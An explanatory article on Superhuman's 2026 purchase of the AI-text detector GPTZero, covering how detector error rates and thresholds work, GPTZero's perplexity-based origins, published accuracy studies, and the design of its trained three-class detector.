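# Superhuman's acquisition of GPTZero, the AI text detection service

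## The acquisition in brief, and how an AI detector is judged

On 23 June 2026 Superhuman, the software company formerly known as Grammarly, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero, a service that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of text. The companies did not disclose the price. Superhuman's best-known product, still called Grammarly, uses AI to correct, rewrite and draft people's prose. GPTZero's customers include teachers, publishers and recruiters who want to know when someone has used such a tool. Washenko (2026), in *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero*, called the acquisition an "odd-seeming move", and The Next Web's *A Princeton grad’s $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman* noted that Grammarly already generated AI text, offered to "humanise" it and flagged it. By October, GPTZero's founders, Edward Tian and Alex Cui, were leading a combined "authenticity"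 team inside Superhuman (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*).

Whether a company that sells AI writing can credibly run a detector depends partly on how well detectors work. Vendors' published figures on this are easy to misread, mostly because of a few terms.

### From score to verdict

A language model is a program that takes some words and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. It learns those probabilities from an enormous body of text, and it writes by repeatedly picking a word and adding it to the text. Prose written this way tends to have characteristic statistical patterns, and an AI detector is a second program that looks for them. The detector can examine only the finished text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game, where an interrogator who is unsure whether a hidden respondent is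 a machine can always ask another question.

The detector computes a score. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago audit of four detectors, denotes this score *s*. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the text is more likely to be AI-generated. To turn the score into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold, τ. The detector calls the text AI if *s* ≥ τ and human if *s* < τ.

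The percentage on the user's screen may measure something different again. Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes in a student's essay and reads "98% AI-generated". That could mean that there is a 98% chance the essay came from AI, that the software found 98% of the sentences AI-like, or that the essay ranked above 98% of some reference collection. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's own researchers, raises a similar complaint about a score of 50%, which could mean certainty that AI wrote half the text or 50% confidence that AI wrote all of it. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers estimate three probabilities for each document (human, AI, or a mixture) and report the most probable label with a level of confidence in it.

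Two rates describe how often the verdicts are right. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly calls AI, or Pr[*s* ≥ τ | human]. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call recall or sensitivity, is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly calls AI, or Pr[*s* ≥ τ | AI]. The detector misses the rest, so a 95% detection rate means a 5% miss rate. Measuring the false-positive rate requires texts that are certainly human. Jabarian and Imas used texts from before 2020, when AI text was scarce. To measure the detection rate, they had four language models write counterparts to the same passages.

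Both rates depend on the threshold τ, and they move together. In a hypothetical set of ten essays, the five written by people score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70, and the five written by AI score 0.40, 0.60, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one human essay (0.70) and misses one AI essay (0.40), so the false-positive rate is 20% and the detection rate is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positive, but the detector then also misses the AI essay at 0.60, and the detection rate falls to 60%. With the threshold at 0.25, the detector catches every AI essay but flags two of the five human essays.

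No threshold sorts all ten correctly, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A better detector might pull them further apart. Schnell shows that there is a limit to this, using an idealised case in which every text comes from one of two equally common sources. The human source produces a given text *x* with probability P_H(*x*), the AI source with probability P_A(*x*), and the detector knows both numbers exactly for every possible text. Its best policy is to name whichever source is likelier to have produced *x*. It will still be wrong whenever the less likely source was the real one. Adding up those cases over all texts gives the smallest average error that any detector can reach:

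½ × Σ min{P_H(*x*), P_A(*x*)}

The sum is the overlap between the two kinds of writing. If the overlap is 10%, the perfect detector still gets 5% of texts wrong. Its error is zero only if the AI could never produce a text that a person might write.

That limit applies to one pair of sources and one amount of text. A longer essay may carry more evidence than a short one. A novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language have different habits, and AI models differ from one another and change with every release. Schnell concludes that a test result describes a detector *on a certain kind of text*. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask whose writing was tested to produce any published rate.

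The threshold matters much more for some products than for others. When Jabarian and Imas raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the false-positive rate of OriginalityAI, a commercial rival of GPTZero, fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, and the share of Claude Opus 4 text it missed rose from about 30% to 42%. GPTZero's false-positive rate did not change, and its miss rate barely did. Almost none of its scores can have fallen between 0.1 and 0.9, so a user who wanted GPTZero to flag text more cautiously would have had to set the threshold above 0.9.

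Where to put the threshold depends on which error does more harm. A website with many fake reviews may accept some false alarms, but a university that might discipline a student over a flag should accept very few. Jabarian and Imas suggest first fixing the highest tolerable false-positive rate, say 1% or 0.5%, then setting each detector's threshold to stay under it and comparing detection rates. This also avoids comparing raw scores, since a 0.8 from one vendor is hardly comparable to a 0.8 from another. Adam and colleagues do the same for open-source detectors, with the cap at 1%, because false positives seriously harm writers. For commercial detectors, they use the verdict given by the vendor's own threshold.

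A detection rate is of little use on its own, because a program that labels everything AI has a detection rate of 100%. In the Chicago audit, an older open-source detector called RoBERTa came close to doing this. It missed less than 5% of AI passages at every threshold in that range, but it also flagged roughly 90% or more of human passages.

### Mixed, polished and humanized text

A text can also combine human and AI writing. A *mixed text* has some passages by a person and some by AI. A *polished text* is one that a person wrote and AI then edited for grammar, clarity or style. Adam and colleagues classify polished text as "AI", along with text that AI wrote outright and text that AI wrote and then reworded. They exclude very lightly edited documents from their polished training examples to lower the risk of mistaking ordinary human writing for polished writing, so a few corrected commas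 should not be enough to get a text labeled "AI". But if a student drafts an essay and has a chatbot polish it, the essay may well get that label.

Whether that is a false positive depends on the rule the reader is trying to enforce. The flag is correct if the course forbids all AI, but it is a false accusation if the course allows help with grammar. Jabarian and Imas raise this question, with Grammarly as their example. They advise schools to set a strict cap on false positives, and expect that most writing with light AI assistance would then pass. The problem is especially awkward for Superhuman, because its core business is polishing what people have written. An error rate from a test of only pure human and pure AI text doesn't cover the kind of document Superhuman's customers produce.

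A *humanizer* is a tool that rewords AI text so that it reads as if a person wrote it. Northern Illinois University's teaching centre describes humanizers as a category of product that emerged alongside the detectors. A humanizer moves the scores of AI texts towards the human end of the scale, below the threshold, which lowers the detection rate. The false-positive rate stays the same because the scores of human texts don't change. A vendor can respond by lowering the threshold, but the detector will then falsely flag more honest writers. Or it can train its detector on humanized text, but it will need fresh examples for as long as the humanizers keep changing.

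### How far to trust a flag

Someone who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which neither of the two rates measures. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, not the share of flagged texts that are human-written.

If a university department receives 1,000 essays, 100 written by AI and 900 by students, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 AI essays and 9 human ones. Nine of the 104 flags, or about 9%, are therefore wrong. Someone who took "1% false positives" to mean that 1% of flags are wrong would underestimate the share of wrong flags by a factor of nearly nine.

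If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector at the same threshold would flag an average of 9.5 AI essays and 9.9 of the 990 human ones. About half of its flags would then be wrong.

| AI essays among 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

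This detector flags 95% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 95. When AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays, a flag raises those odds from 1:9 to 95:9. When AI wrote 10, it raises them from 1:99 to 95:99, slightly below even. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the odds start much lower in the second.

Schnell gives the example of a weaker detector, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If AI wrote half of the essays it checks, 95% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote 1% of them, only about 16% of its flags are correct, because out of 10,000 essays it flags 95 written by AI and 495 written by people.

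The best threshold therefore depends on how common AI text is. When it is rare, a low false-positive rate matters much more than a high detection rate. If the department adopted a stricter setting that cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 85%, the effect would depend on the pile. With 10 AI essays in it, the share of flags that are wrong would fall from about half to about a tenth, and the detector would miss one more AI essay on average. With 500, 99% of flags were already correct under the old setting, and the stricter one would miss another 50 AI essays.

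The share of AI text can also change fast. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, counting only high-confidence "AI" labels. It flagged almost no applicants in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have affected the essays. By 2025, it flagged at least one of the five essays from 56% of applicants, so the share of essays flagged must be lower. The few flags in the early years were almost certainly all mistakes, however good the detector, while a flag in 2025 is far more likely to be right.

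Usually nobody knows the share of AI texts in advance, but it can be estimated if both error rates are known. It equals the share flagged minus the false-positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. For the department with 104 flags, that is (10.4% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 10%, which is the correct share. The estimate is reliable only if both rates are accurate for the essays in question. Isley and colleagues make no such correction and think their 56% is probably too low, because vendors set their detectors to avoid false positives and so miss a good deal of AI text.

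The share of AI-written essays in the whole pile is only a starting point for judging a single essay. A teacher who has read the student's earlier work or watched the draft develop has reason to start from different odds.

False flags also add up across essays. At a 1% false-flag rate, an honest applicant who submits five essays has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. In Northern Illinois University's national example, 2.235 million new American college students write ten essays each, for a total of 22.35 million. A 1% rate would produce 223,500 false flags if students wrote every essay themselves.

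When Superhuman announced the purchase, it argued that a second detector would help, since each detector learns from different data and looks for different signals, and two of them can disagree about the same sentence. Suppose that two detectors each have a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent. Counting a text as AI only when both flag it would cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% while still detecting about 90% of AI texts. But the errors are probably not independent. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written English-test essays by non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%. If the errors had been independent, all seven detectors should have agreed in wrongly flagging about three essays at most, but they agreed on 18.

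## GPTZero's start: scoring how predictable a text is, 2023 to 2024

Edward Tian wrote the first version of GPTZero over the winter break of his last year at Princeton, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He wrote it in a café in three days, according to Castagnone of the *South China Morning Post*. Tian studied computer science but wanted to be a journalist. He had worked with Bellingcat, an investigative outlet that uses public sources, and with a BBC team reporting on disinformation, and he had just accepted a fellowship at the *New York Times*, Lichtenberg reports.

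Tian put the program on a free page hosted by Streamlit, a company that runs small web apps. Smithsonian Magazine dates this to 2 January 2023 and Castagnone to 3 January. Within a week 30,000 people had tried it, and the site had crashed. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian gives a figure of half a million users in the first week. This is hard to reconcile with an early interview in which he told Castagnone that 80,000 people had used it since launch. The half million may count visits.

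Alex Cui, a friend from secondary school in Toronto, soon joined as chief technology officer. He was doing research on self-driving vehicles at the University of Toronto. As an undergraduate he had helped to build Open Mind, a browser extension against fake news that got him onto national television. But the team was slow to build a bigger product after it, and Cui told Lichtenberg that this time he wanted to "drop everything, launch something". GPTZero (2023) announced that he had dropped out of a PhD to join. The University of Toronto's *Finding ChatGPT* reports that he finished a master's degree that June, and the university is probably the more reliable source on its own degrees. He may also have given up plans for a doctorate.

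### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model writes by picking words that it rates as likely, so text from one model should look predictable to another. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) had already applied this idea in a tool that highlights each word according to how predictable it is in context. That tool leaves the reader to judge whether a model wrote the text, whereas GPTZero's first version gave a verdict.

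To do this it used a stand-in, a language model similar to the one behind ChatGPT. The stand-in goes through the text one word at a time and computes the probability of the word that actually comes next, given the words before it. Tian's example is a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". The model would give "assistant" a high probability as the next word and "potato" a very low one. The detector then combines the probabilities of all *N* words into a single number, the *perplexity*:

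exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word | preceding words))

The logarithm of a word's probability is zero if the word was certain and grows more negative as the word becomes less likely. The formula averages these logarithms, removes the minus sign and takes the exponential to undo the logarithm. The result is 1 if the model gave every word a probability of 1, and rises as the words become less likely.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to the four words of a text, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39, and their average is −1.04. The perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.8 equally likely words. If the last word were instead "potato", with a probability of 0.01, the average logarithm would fall to −1.84 and the perplexity would rise to 6.3.

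One odd word more than doubled the score because the text was so short. In a 400-word essay, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by less than 1%, so the score is much steadier for a long text than for a short one.

Real prose is far less predictable than this example. Tian's rule of thumb was that a text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human. A perplexity of 85 corresponds to a typical word probability of about 1.2%. Tian adds that perplexity has no absolute scale. A different stand-in model would assign different probabilities to the same words, so the cut-off of 85 applies only to the model GPTZero was using.

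The other measure was *burstiness*, which GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* defines as how much the perplexity varies over a document. Anyone can write one predictable sentence by accident, but Tian argues that people tend to vary their wording and sentence structure, while a model applies the same rule to every word, so its text stays about equally predictable throughout.

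For example, two four-sentence texts might have sentence perplexities of 28, 30, 32 and 30, and of 10, 20, 25 and 65. Both average 30, so average perplexity alone cannot separate them. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 1.4 for the first text and 21 for the second. The second is much burstier, which would suggest a human author. GPTZero had no fixed threshold for burstiness and weighed it together with perplexity and several other features.

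### Why predictable people get flagged

The formula uses only the probabilities of the words, so it doesn't measure who wrote them. A low perplexity shows that a text is predictable, as plenty of human writing is.

Detectors can misclassify plain human writing as AI-generated. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who tested several detectors in 2023, explains in Scimex's *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers* that common English words produce a low perplexity score, while "complex and fancier words" make a text look human. Formulaic writing has the same problem. Lab report methods sections, cover letters and exam essays built on a taught template all use phrases that appear many times in a model's training data. Measuring burstiness may not help, since the style of these texts often varies little from one sentence to the next.

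The most extreme case is widely copied text, such as a famous speech or a standard software licence. It may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, and the model may then predict it almost word for word. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, which is probably lower than that of nearly anything ChatGPT would write. By this measure, human text looks more like AI writing the better known it is. Something similar may have happened to Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness. Pastis (2023) reported in *Don’t use AI detectors for anything important* that Shane's published book had failed a detector, though a single case can't show whether training data was the cause.

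The method can also miss AI text because *p*(word | preceding words) leaves out the user's instructions. If someone asks a chatbot for a story narrated by an AI potato, the chatbot is likely to use the word "potato". The detector's model doesn't receive the request, so it gives the word a lower probability, which makes the text look more like human writing.

A user can also ask a model directly for surprising words. In 2019, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush thought that forcing a model to pick unlikely words would make its text less coherent, and so might make it harder to fool human readers. By 2023, ChatGPT could do it well enough to evade detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then told it to "elevate" each one with literary language. The highest detection rate fell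 from 100% to 13%. Doing the same with technical language on 145 scientific abstracts lowered the highest rate from 68% to 28%.

### What the error studies of 2023 found

In May 2023, GPTZero claimed 99% accuracy on human text and about 85% on AI text, according to ETCentric's *GPTZero Fights Online AI Disinformation, School Plagiarism*. Tangermann had got worse results when trying the app within a week of its launch, and estimated in *There's a Problem With That App That Detects GPT-Written Text* that a teacher relying on it would falsely accuse nearly 20% of innocent students.

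In the best-known test, Liang and colleagues, a Stanford group that included Zou, checked 91 English-test essays with seven detectors, including GPTZero, all accessed on 15 March 2023. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 test essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

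The two groups of writers differ in age and in the task they were given, as well as in first language, so the gap alone does not show that predictable wording caused the flags. Two other results suggest that it did. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. And when the researchers had ChatGPT replace the test-takers' vocabulary with that of a native speaker, the average flag rate dropped from 61% to 12%. Editing by AI made the essays look more human, which makes sense if the detectors were mostly measuring how surprising the words were.

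The researchers also did the reverse and had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, which raised the flag rate from 5% to 57%. This is weaker evidence because the simplified essays contained ChatGPT's wording, and flagging them was not clearly wrong.

The sample was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The 61% is an average over seven products, and the paper's text gives no separate figure for GPTZero.

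Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) report on GPTZero separately in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. Nine researchers in Europe and Mexico prepared six documents each. One was their own writing in English, and another was their own writing in a different language, translated with Google Translate or DeepL. Two came straight from ChatGPT. The last two also came from ChatGPT, but the researchers edited one by hand and reworded the other with Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool. They had never put their own writing online or attached it to an email, so that no language model could have trained on it. Between March and May 2023, they ran all 54 documents through 14 detectors, a total of 756 tests.

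None of the 14 detectors got 80% of the documents right. By the strictest count, which gives no credit for a hedged answer, Turnitin came first with 76% and GPTZero tied for eighth with 54%. Most of the tools erred towards calling text human, but GPTZero erred towards calling it AI. It flagged three of the nine texts written in English by people, and no other tool flagged any. It also missed the fewest AI texts, 3 of 36, while Turnitin, the next best, missed 10.

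At the time, GPTZero gave one of three verdicts: a text was likely to be written entirely by a human, might include parts written by AI, or was likely to be written entirely by AI. Weber-Wulff and colleagues awarded different points for each, so readers can work out from the scores how many of the 54 verdicts were of each kind.

| Documents | Entirely human | May include AI parts | Entirely AI |
|---|---|---|---|
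| Human, written in English (9) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Human, machine-translated (9) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, unedited (18) | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand (9) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT, reworded by Quillbot (9) | 1 | 5 | 3 |

GPTZero gave its hedged verdict in all nine false flags. Weber-Wulff and colleagues count that verdict as an accusation because they believe a typical teacher would act on it. Counted that way, GPTZero had a false-positive rate of 50% and a detection rate of 92%, so a flag multiplied the odds of AI authorship by only about 1.8. If AI had written a tenth of the essays, more than four in five flags would have been wrong.

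A teacher who acted only on the verdict "entirely AI" would have accused none of the 18 human authors and caught 20 of the 36 AI texts, or 56%. Acting on the middle verdict as well would have caught more AI texts but accused more human authors. The stricter rule would have been much safer, although 18 texts are too few to rule out a true false-positive rate of about 10%.

GPTZero flagged half of the human texts, but human texts accounted for only 9 of its 42 flags, or 21%, because two-thirds of the documents came from ChatGPT. These numbers don't support the paper's claim that half of GPTZero's positive classifications would be false accusations. The paper's conclusion that the tool was unsuitable for academic use still seems right for anyone who would have treated the hedged verdict as an accusation.

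Six of the nine false flags were on machine-translated texts. People had written the original sentences, but software had chosen the English words, so whether those flags were errors depends, as with polished text, on what the reader wants to forbid. The other three flags were on ordinary English writing and are harder to excuse. The test included only nine ordinary English texts, so the true rate of false flags on such writing could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

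*AI for scientific integrity* summarises another early study, in which GPTZero flagged AI text much less often. Researchers compared answers by ChatGPT and by students in 32 university courses. GPTZero missed 32% of the AI answers, and 95% after an automatic paraphraser had reworded them. Weber-Wulff and colleagues found that it missed only one of nine paraphrased texts. The studies may have counted the hedged verdict differently, or GPTZero may have changed between the tests.

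These numbers come from tests of early 2023 detectors, and GPTZero has since replaced the version that both Liang and Weber-Wulff tested. GPTZero reports that its November 2026 model flagged none of the same 91 English-test essays. In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew its classifier, also among the 14 tools Weber-Wulff tested, because of low accuracy.

### Funding and a change of method

Investors funded GPTZero despite the early error reports. On 10 May 2023, while Tian was still a student, the company announced that it had raised $3.5 million, mainly from Uncork Capital, a venture capital firm, and Neo, a startup accelerator. Other investors included Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI, and former chief executives of the *New York Times* and Reuters. Fast Company Middle East's *This AI detection tool raised $3.5 million to check the internet* reported that the company had 10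 employees and 1.2 million registered users, and also mentioned the Stanford findings on non-native writers.

Schools were the first market, and GPTZero said it had formed partnerships with more than 40 education technology organisations in the month before the announcement. But Tian told Fast Company that the investors wanted a tool for journalism, a "filter for the internet" against disinformation. He also expected AI developers to become customers, because they train their models on text from the web and would need a way to filter out the growing amount written by earlier models.

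GPTZero says that it stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, when it moved to a detector trained on examples of human and AI text. The company is the only source for that date. Its help page still described both measures as in use in September 2025, though the page may have been out of date. The July 2026 version notes the change.

In June 2024 GPTZero (2024) announced another $10 million, in a round led by the venture firm Footwork. Uncork, Neo and the two former news executives invested again. Nikhil Basu Trivedi of Footwork praised the company's aim of building "an independent layer" to measure and preserve authentic content online, and GPTZero promised that individuals, "not AI companies", would decide how to measure the use of AI. Independence from companies that sell AI writing was thus part of GPTZero's appeal to investors, though two years later it agreed to join one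 such company, Superhuman.

By then, GPTZero had 4 million users, four times as many as a year earlier, according to McKay in *GPTZero Raises $10 Million in Series A Funding for Responsible AI Adoption*. Its customers included hiring managers, grant-writing organisations, government procurement agencies and people who label training data for AI. Annual recurring revenue had grown by 500% in six months, though McKay gives no starting figure. The company had been profitable for several months and had more than $13 million in the bank, nearly as much as the $13.5 million it had raised in total.

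## How GPTZero's trained detector works

GPTZero's perplexity score was replaced by a neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical settings. The network learns to detect AI writing from examples instead of following a formula. The company feeds it texts of known origin, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the settings to bring the network's guesses closer to the right answers.

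The fullest account of this system is the February 2026 paper by Adam and colleagues, which GPTZero's *Make groundbreaking insights with AI detection* describes as a "high-level walkthrough". The paper leaves out the network's architecture and training settings, which the company keeps secret. Seven of the ten authors list GPTZero as an affiliation and the other three did the work while they were there, so the description and the test results both come from the company that sells the detector.

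### What the detector learns from

Adam and colleagues list about 28.5 million documents in the company's training database, including 16 million news articles and 8 million other web articles. Only 234,000 are essays, less than 1% of the total, even though schools were GPTZero's first market. That may not be a problem, because the company can give some kinds of text priority in training. The human texts and some of the AI texts come from public collections. The company generates the other AI texts by prompting models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Some of the AI texts have also been through rewording software, so that the detector learns to recognise reworded AI text too.

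A trained detector will use any difference between the human and AI examples, including accidental ones. In one collection of scientific writing, a human example is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while its AI counterpart has normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on enough such pairs could classify them very accurately by checking for capital letters, but it would also label any properly typed paper as AI. The researchers look for such quirks with statistical methods and by reading samples.

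Adam (2026) acknowledged in *A New Dawn of More Meaningful AI Text Detection* that an earlier detector's verdict had, on rare occasions, depended on a document's headings. Since August 2026, the detector has ignored headings.

The detector also has to keep up with new language models. Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, count 15 releases in 2025. *GPTZero's Massive AI Detector Update for Summer 2025* (Napier, 2025) reports that one of these, version 3.7b, caught 95% of texts by GPT-5 at a false-positive rate of 1%, although it had not trained on any GPT-5 text. Successive models apparently write similarly enough for a detector to recognise a new one. But the same version caught only 90% of texts by o3, an older OpenAI model that was in its training data, and Adam and colleagues mention poor results on much weaker models such as GPT-2.

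GPTZero also trained version 3.7b on human texts edited with common grammar-correction apps. Napier doesn't name the apps or say whether those texts were labeled human or polished. If they were labeled human, the detector was being trained to ignore the kind of help Grammarly is best known for.

The 2023 detectors often flagged people writing in a second language. GPTZero says it also uses a separate classifier to predict whether a writer is likely to be working in a second language, and that its detector takes the prediction into account. The paper doesn't mention this step and reports no separate results for second-language writers of English.

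### From a document to three probabilities

The software first cleans up a submitted document, for instance by removing extra spaces. The network can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software splits a long document into consecutive windows that don't overlap. Each window is several hundred words long, according to Adam's *How We're Making Advanced Scan Highlighting Even More Accurate*. A paragraph can get a different score on its own than inside an essay, because the surrounding text in the window affects its score.

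The network estimates three probabilities (human, AI and mixed, adding up to 1) for each window, and the software combines these estimates into one result. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as possible methods but don't say which one the software uses. If three windows have AI probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65, the median 0.90 and the maximum 0.95, so the choice of method could change the verdict on a long document.

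The Mixed class is what removes the ambiguity of a "50% AI" score. A detector with only two classes might give 50% both to an essay whose second half came from a chatbot and to one that it simply can't place. With three classes, the results could look like this:

| | Human | AI | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half human, half chatbot | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Human or AI, detector can't tell | 49% | 49% | 2% |

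The percentages now express only the detector's confidence. The sentence scores, described below, show how much of the text looks AI-written. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* describes a human-written article, polished by ChatGPT, that scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. The 57% is the probability that the article is mixed, but a reader could still easily mistake it for the share that AI wrote.

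To test whether the third class, Mixed, was useful, Adam and colleagues trained three versions of the detector. One had a Mixed class, one counted every mixed document as AI, and one labeled each mixed document by whichever source had written more of its sentences. On purely human and purely AI documents, all three scored a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text about 96% of the time (a measure known as AUC).

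The versions without a Mixed class had to infer a mixture from the average of their sentence scores. They did worse on the full test set of 40,000 documents, a fifth of which were mixed. This is unsurprising because averaging loses information. For example, ten sentences that each score 0.5 have the same average as five that score 0 and five that score 1.

### Finer labels, and what counts as polished

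The paper divides its AI class into pure, polished and reworded text. If the network assigns a high probability to the AI class but not to any one subclass, it can return the broader label.

The product puts polished text under Mixed, according to GPTZero's *What do AI subclass categories mean?* and to Adam and Cui, who describe a newer version than the one in the paper. A student who writes an essay and has a chatbot polish it would see "Mixed" with a "polished" tag, whereas the paper's scheme would give "AI". The underlying detection may be the same, but a teacher is likely to react quite differently to "Mixed" than to "AI".

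To teach the network what polished text looks like, the researchers took human texts and had a language model improve each one, with instructions such as to fix the spelling and grammar. They kept a result only if its similarity to the original fell between two bounds:

τ_min ≤ sim(original, polished) ≤ τ_max

Their measure of similarity is the Levenshtein ratio. It is based on the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A common version divides that number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1, so identical texts score 1. The real bounds are secret, but with bounds of 0.4 and 0.9, three rewrites of "The dog run fast." would fare as follows:

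| Rewrite | Character edits | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog runs fast. | 1 | 0.94 | Reject: too close to the original |
| The dog runs quickly. | 8 | 0.62 | Keep |
| Canines sprint. | 14 | 0.18 | Reject: too far from the original |

The upper bound protects ordinary human writing. The lower bound excludes rewrites like the last, which keeps so little of the original that a model could have written it without seeing it. The network couldn't distinguish such a rewrite from pure AI text. The researchers prefer counting characters to comparing meanings because polishing mostly changes the style.

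In *Behind the Scenes*, Napier gives an example of the filter applied to rewrites of a news story about Scottish mountain plants. The filter rejected one version that mostly swapped a few words, such as "contributed" for "led", and another that reordered the story and added explanations not in the original. An acceptable version kept the story's order but rephrased most of its sentences.

In the paper's test, the detector correctly identified 4,175 of 4,631 polished texts, or 90%. It labeled 5% as AI and 4% as human, and the texts it labeled as AI tended to have changed more during polishing. Napier reports that an earlier version, on a different test, correctly identified 65% of AI-edited documents and labeled 24% as AI and 11% as human.

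The 4,631 texts probably went through the same filter. If so, the 90% figure doesn't cover lightly edited writing, such as an essay with a few of Grammarly's corrections. Napier named Grammarly as an example of the help that the "polished" label indicates, and added that such work was still original.

### Scoring each sentence

The network also gives each sentence a probability of being AI-generated. It uses only two classes for sentences, human and AI, because Adam and colleagues know of no clear definition of a mixed sentence.

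The network learns both tasks at once. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong its guesses are, and the training procedure adjusts the settings to reduce it. GPTZero's loss has two parts:

L = L_document + α · L_sentence

Each part is a cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. It is largest when the network is confident and wrong. The number α sets how much the sentences count relative to the document.

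Suppose a mixed document has four sentences, the first two written by a person and the last two by AI. If the network gives "Mixed" a probability of 0.8, the document loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If it gives the correct labels of the four sentences probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, their losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.51, which average 0.24. With α at 0.5, the total loss is 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.34. The last sentence contributes most to the sentence loss because its correct label has the lowest probability, so improving that prediction can reduce the sentence loss the most.

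If α were zero, the network would learn nothing from the sentence labels, while a very high α would make training prioritize classifying sentences over classifying the whole document. GPTZero doesn't disclose the value it uses, but it tells users that results for whole documents are more reliable than those for sentences.

### The last adjustment

Before the user sees a result, a final function adjusts the three document probabilities, mainly to turn unconfident AI and Mixed verdicts into Human ones. A document at 45% AI, 35% human and 20% mixed would be "AI" if the highest probability decided the verdict, but this step might make it "Human". Adam and colleagues justify the step by saying that false accusations do harm and that most users will never set their own threshold. They don't report how many false positives it prevents or how many extra misses it causes.

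The step is also meant to improve calibration. A detector is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure this, the researchers sort documents into *M* groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of documents in the group:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / *n*) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

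B_m is one group and *n* is the total number of documents. On 27,000 documents, the adjustment reduced this error only slightly, from 0.074 to 0.070, so the main argument for the adjustment is its effect on false positives.

Users see a class and a confidence level. In October 2026, GPTZero put the error rate below 2% for "highly confident" results, at around 10% for "moderately confident" ones and at 14% or more for "uncertain" ones. Adam's *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, another company page, puts it below 1% for the highest level and explains that this is an average over an internal test set, so a teacher's own error rate may differ. Because the software favors "Human" in uncertain cases, an uncertain "Human" verdict is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

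### Deep Scan

A teacher who gets an "AI" verdict will probably want to know what in the essay caused it. Deep Scan, which the product calls Advanced Scan, gives each sentence a second score, δ, for how much its presence changes the probability that the document is AI-generated. The first score doesn't measure this, since a sentence can look machine-written and still have little effect on the overall result.

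GPTZero uses two techniques, occlusion and saliency, to estimate how parts of a text affect the detector's output. Occlusion removes part of the text and runs the detector again. For example, if an essay's AI probability falls from 0.92 to 0.70 without the third sentence, that sentence scores +0.22. If the probability rises from 0.92 to 0.97 without the fifth sentence, that sentence scores −0.05 because it was making the essay look more human. The product highlights sentences with positive scores in yellow and those with negative scores in green. Saliency estimates which words the output is most sensitive to. GPTZero keeps secret how it combines the two techniques.

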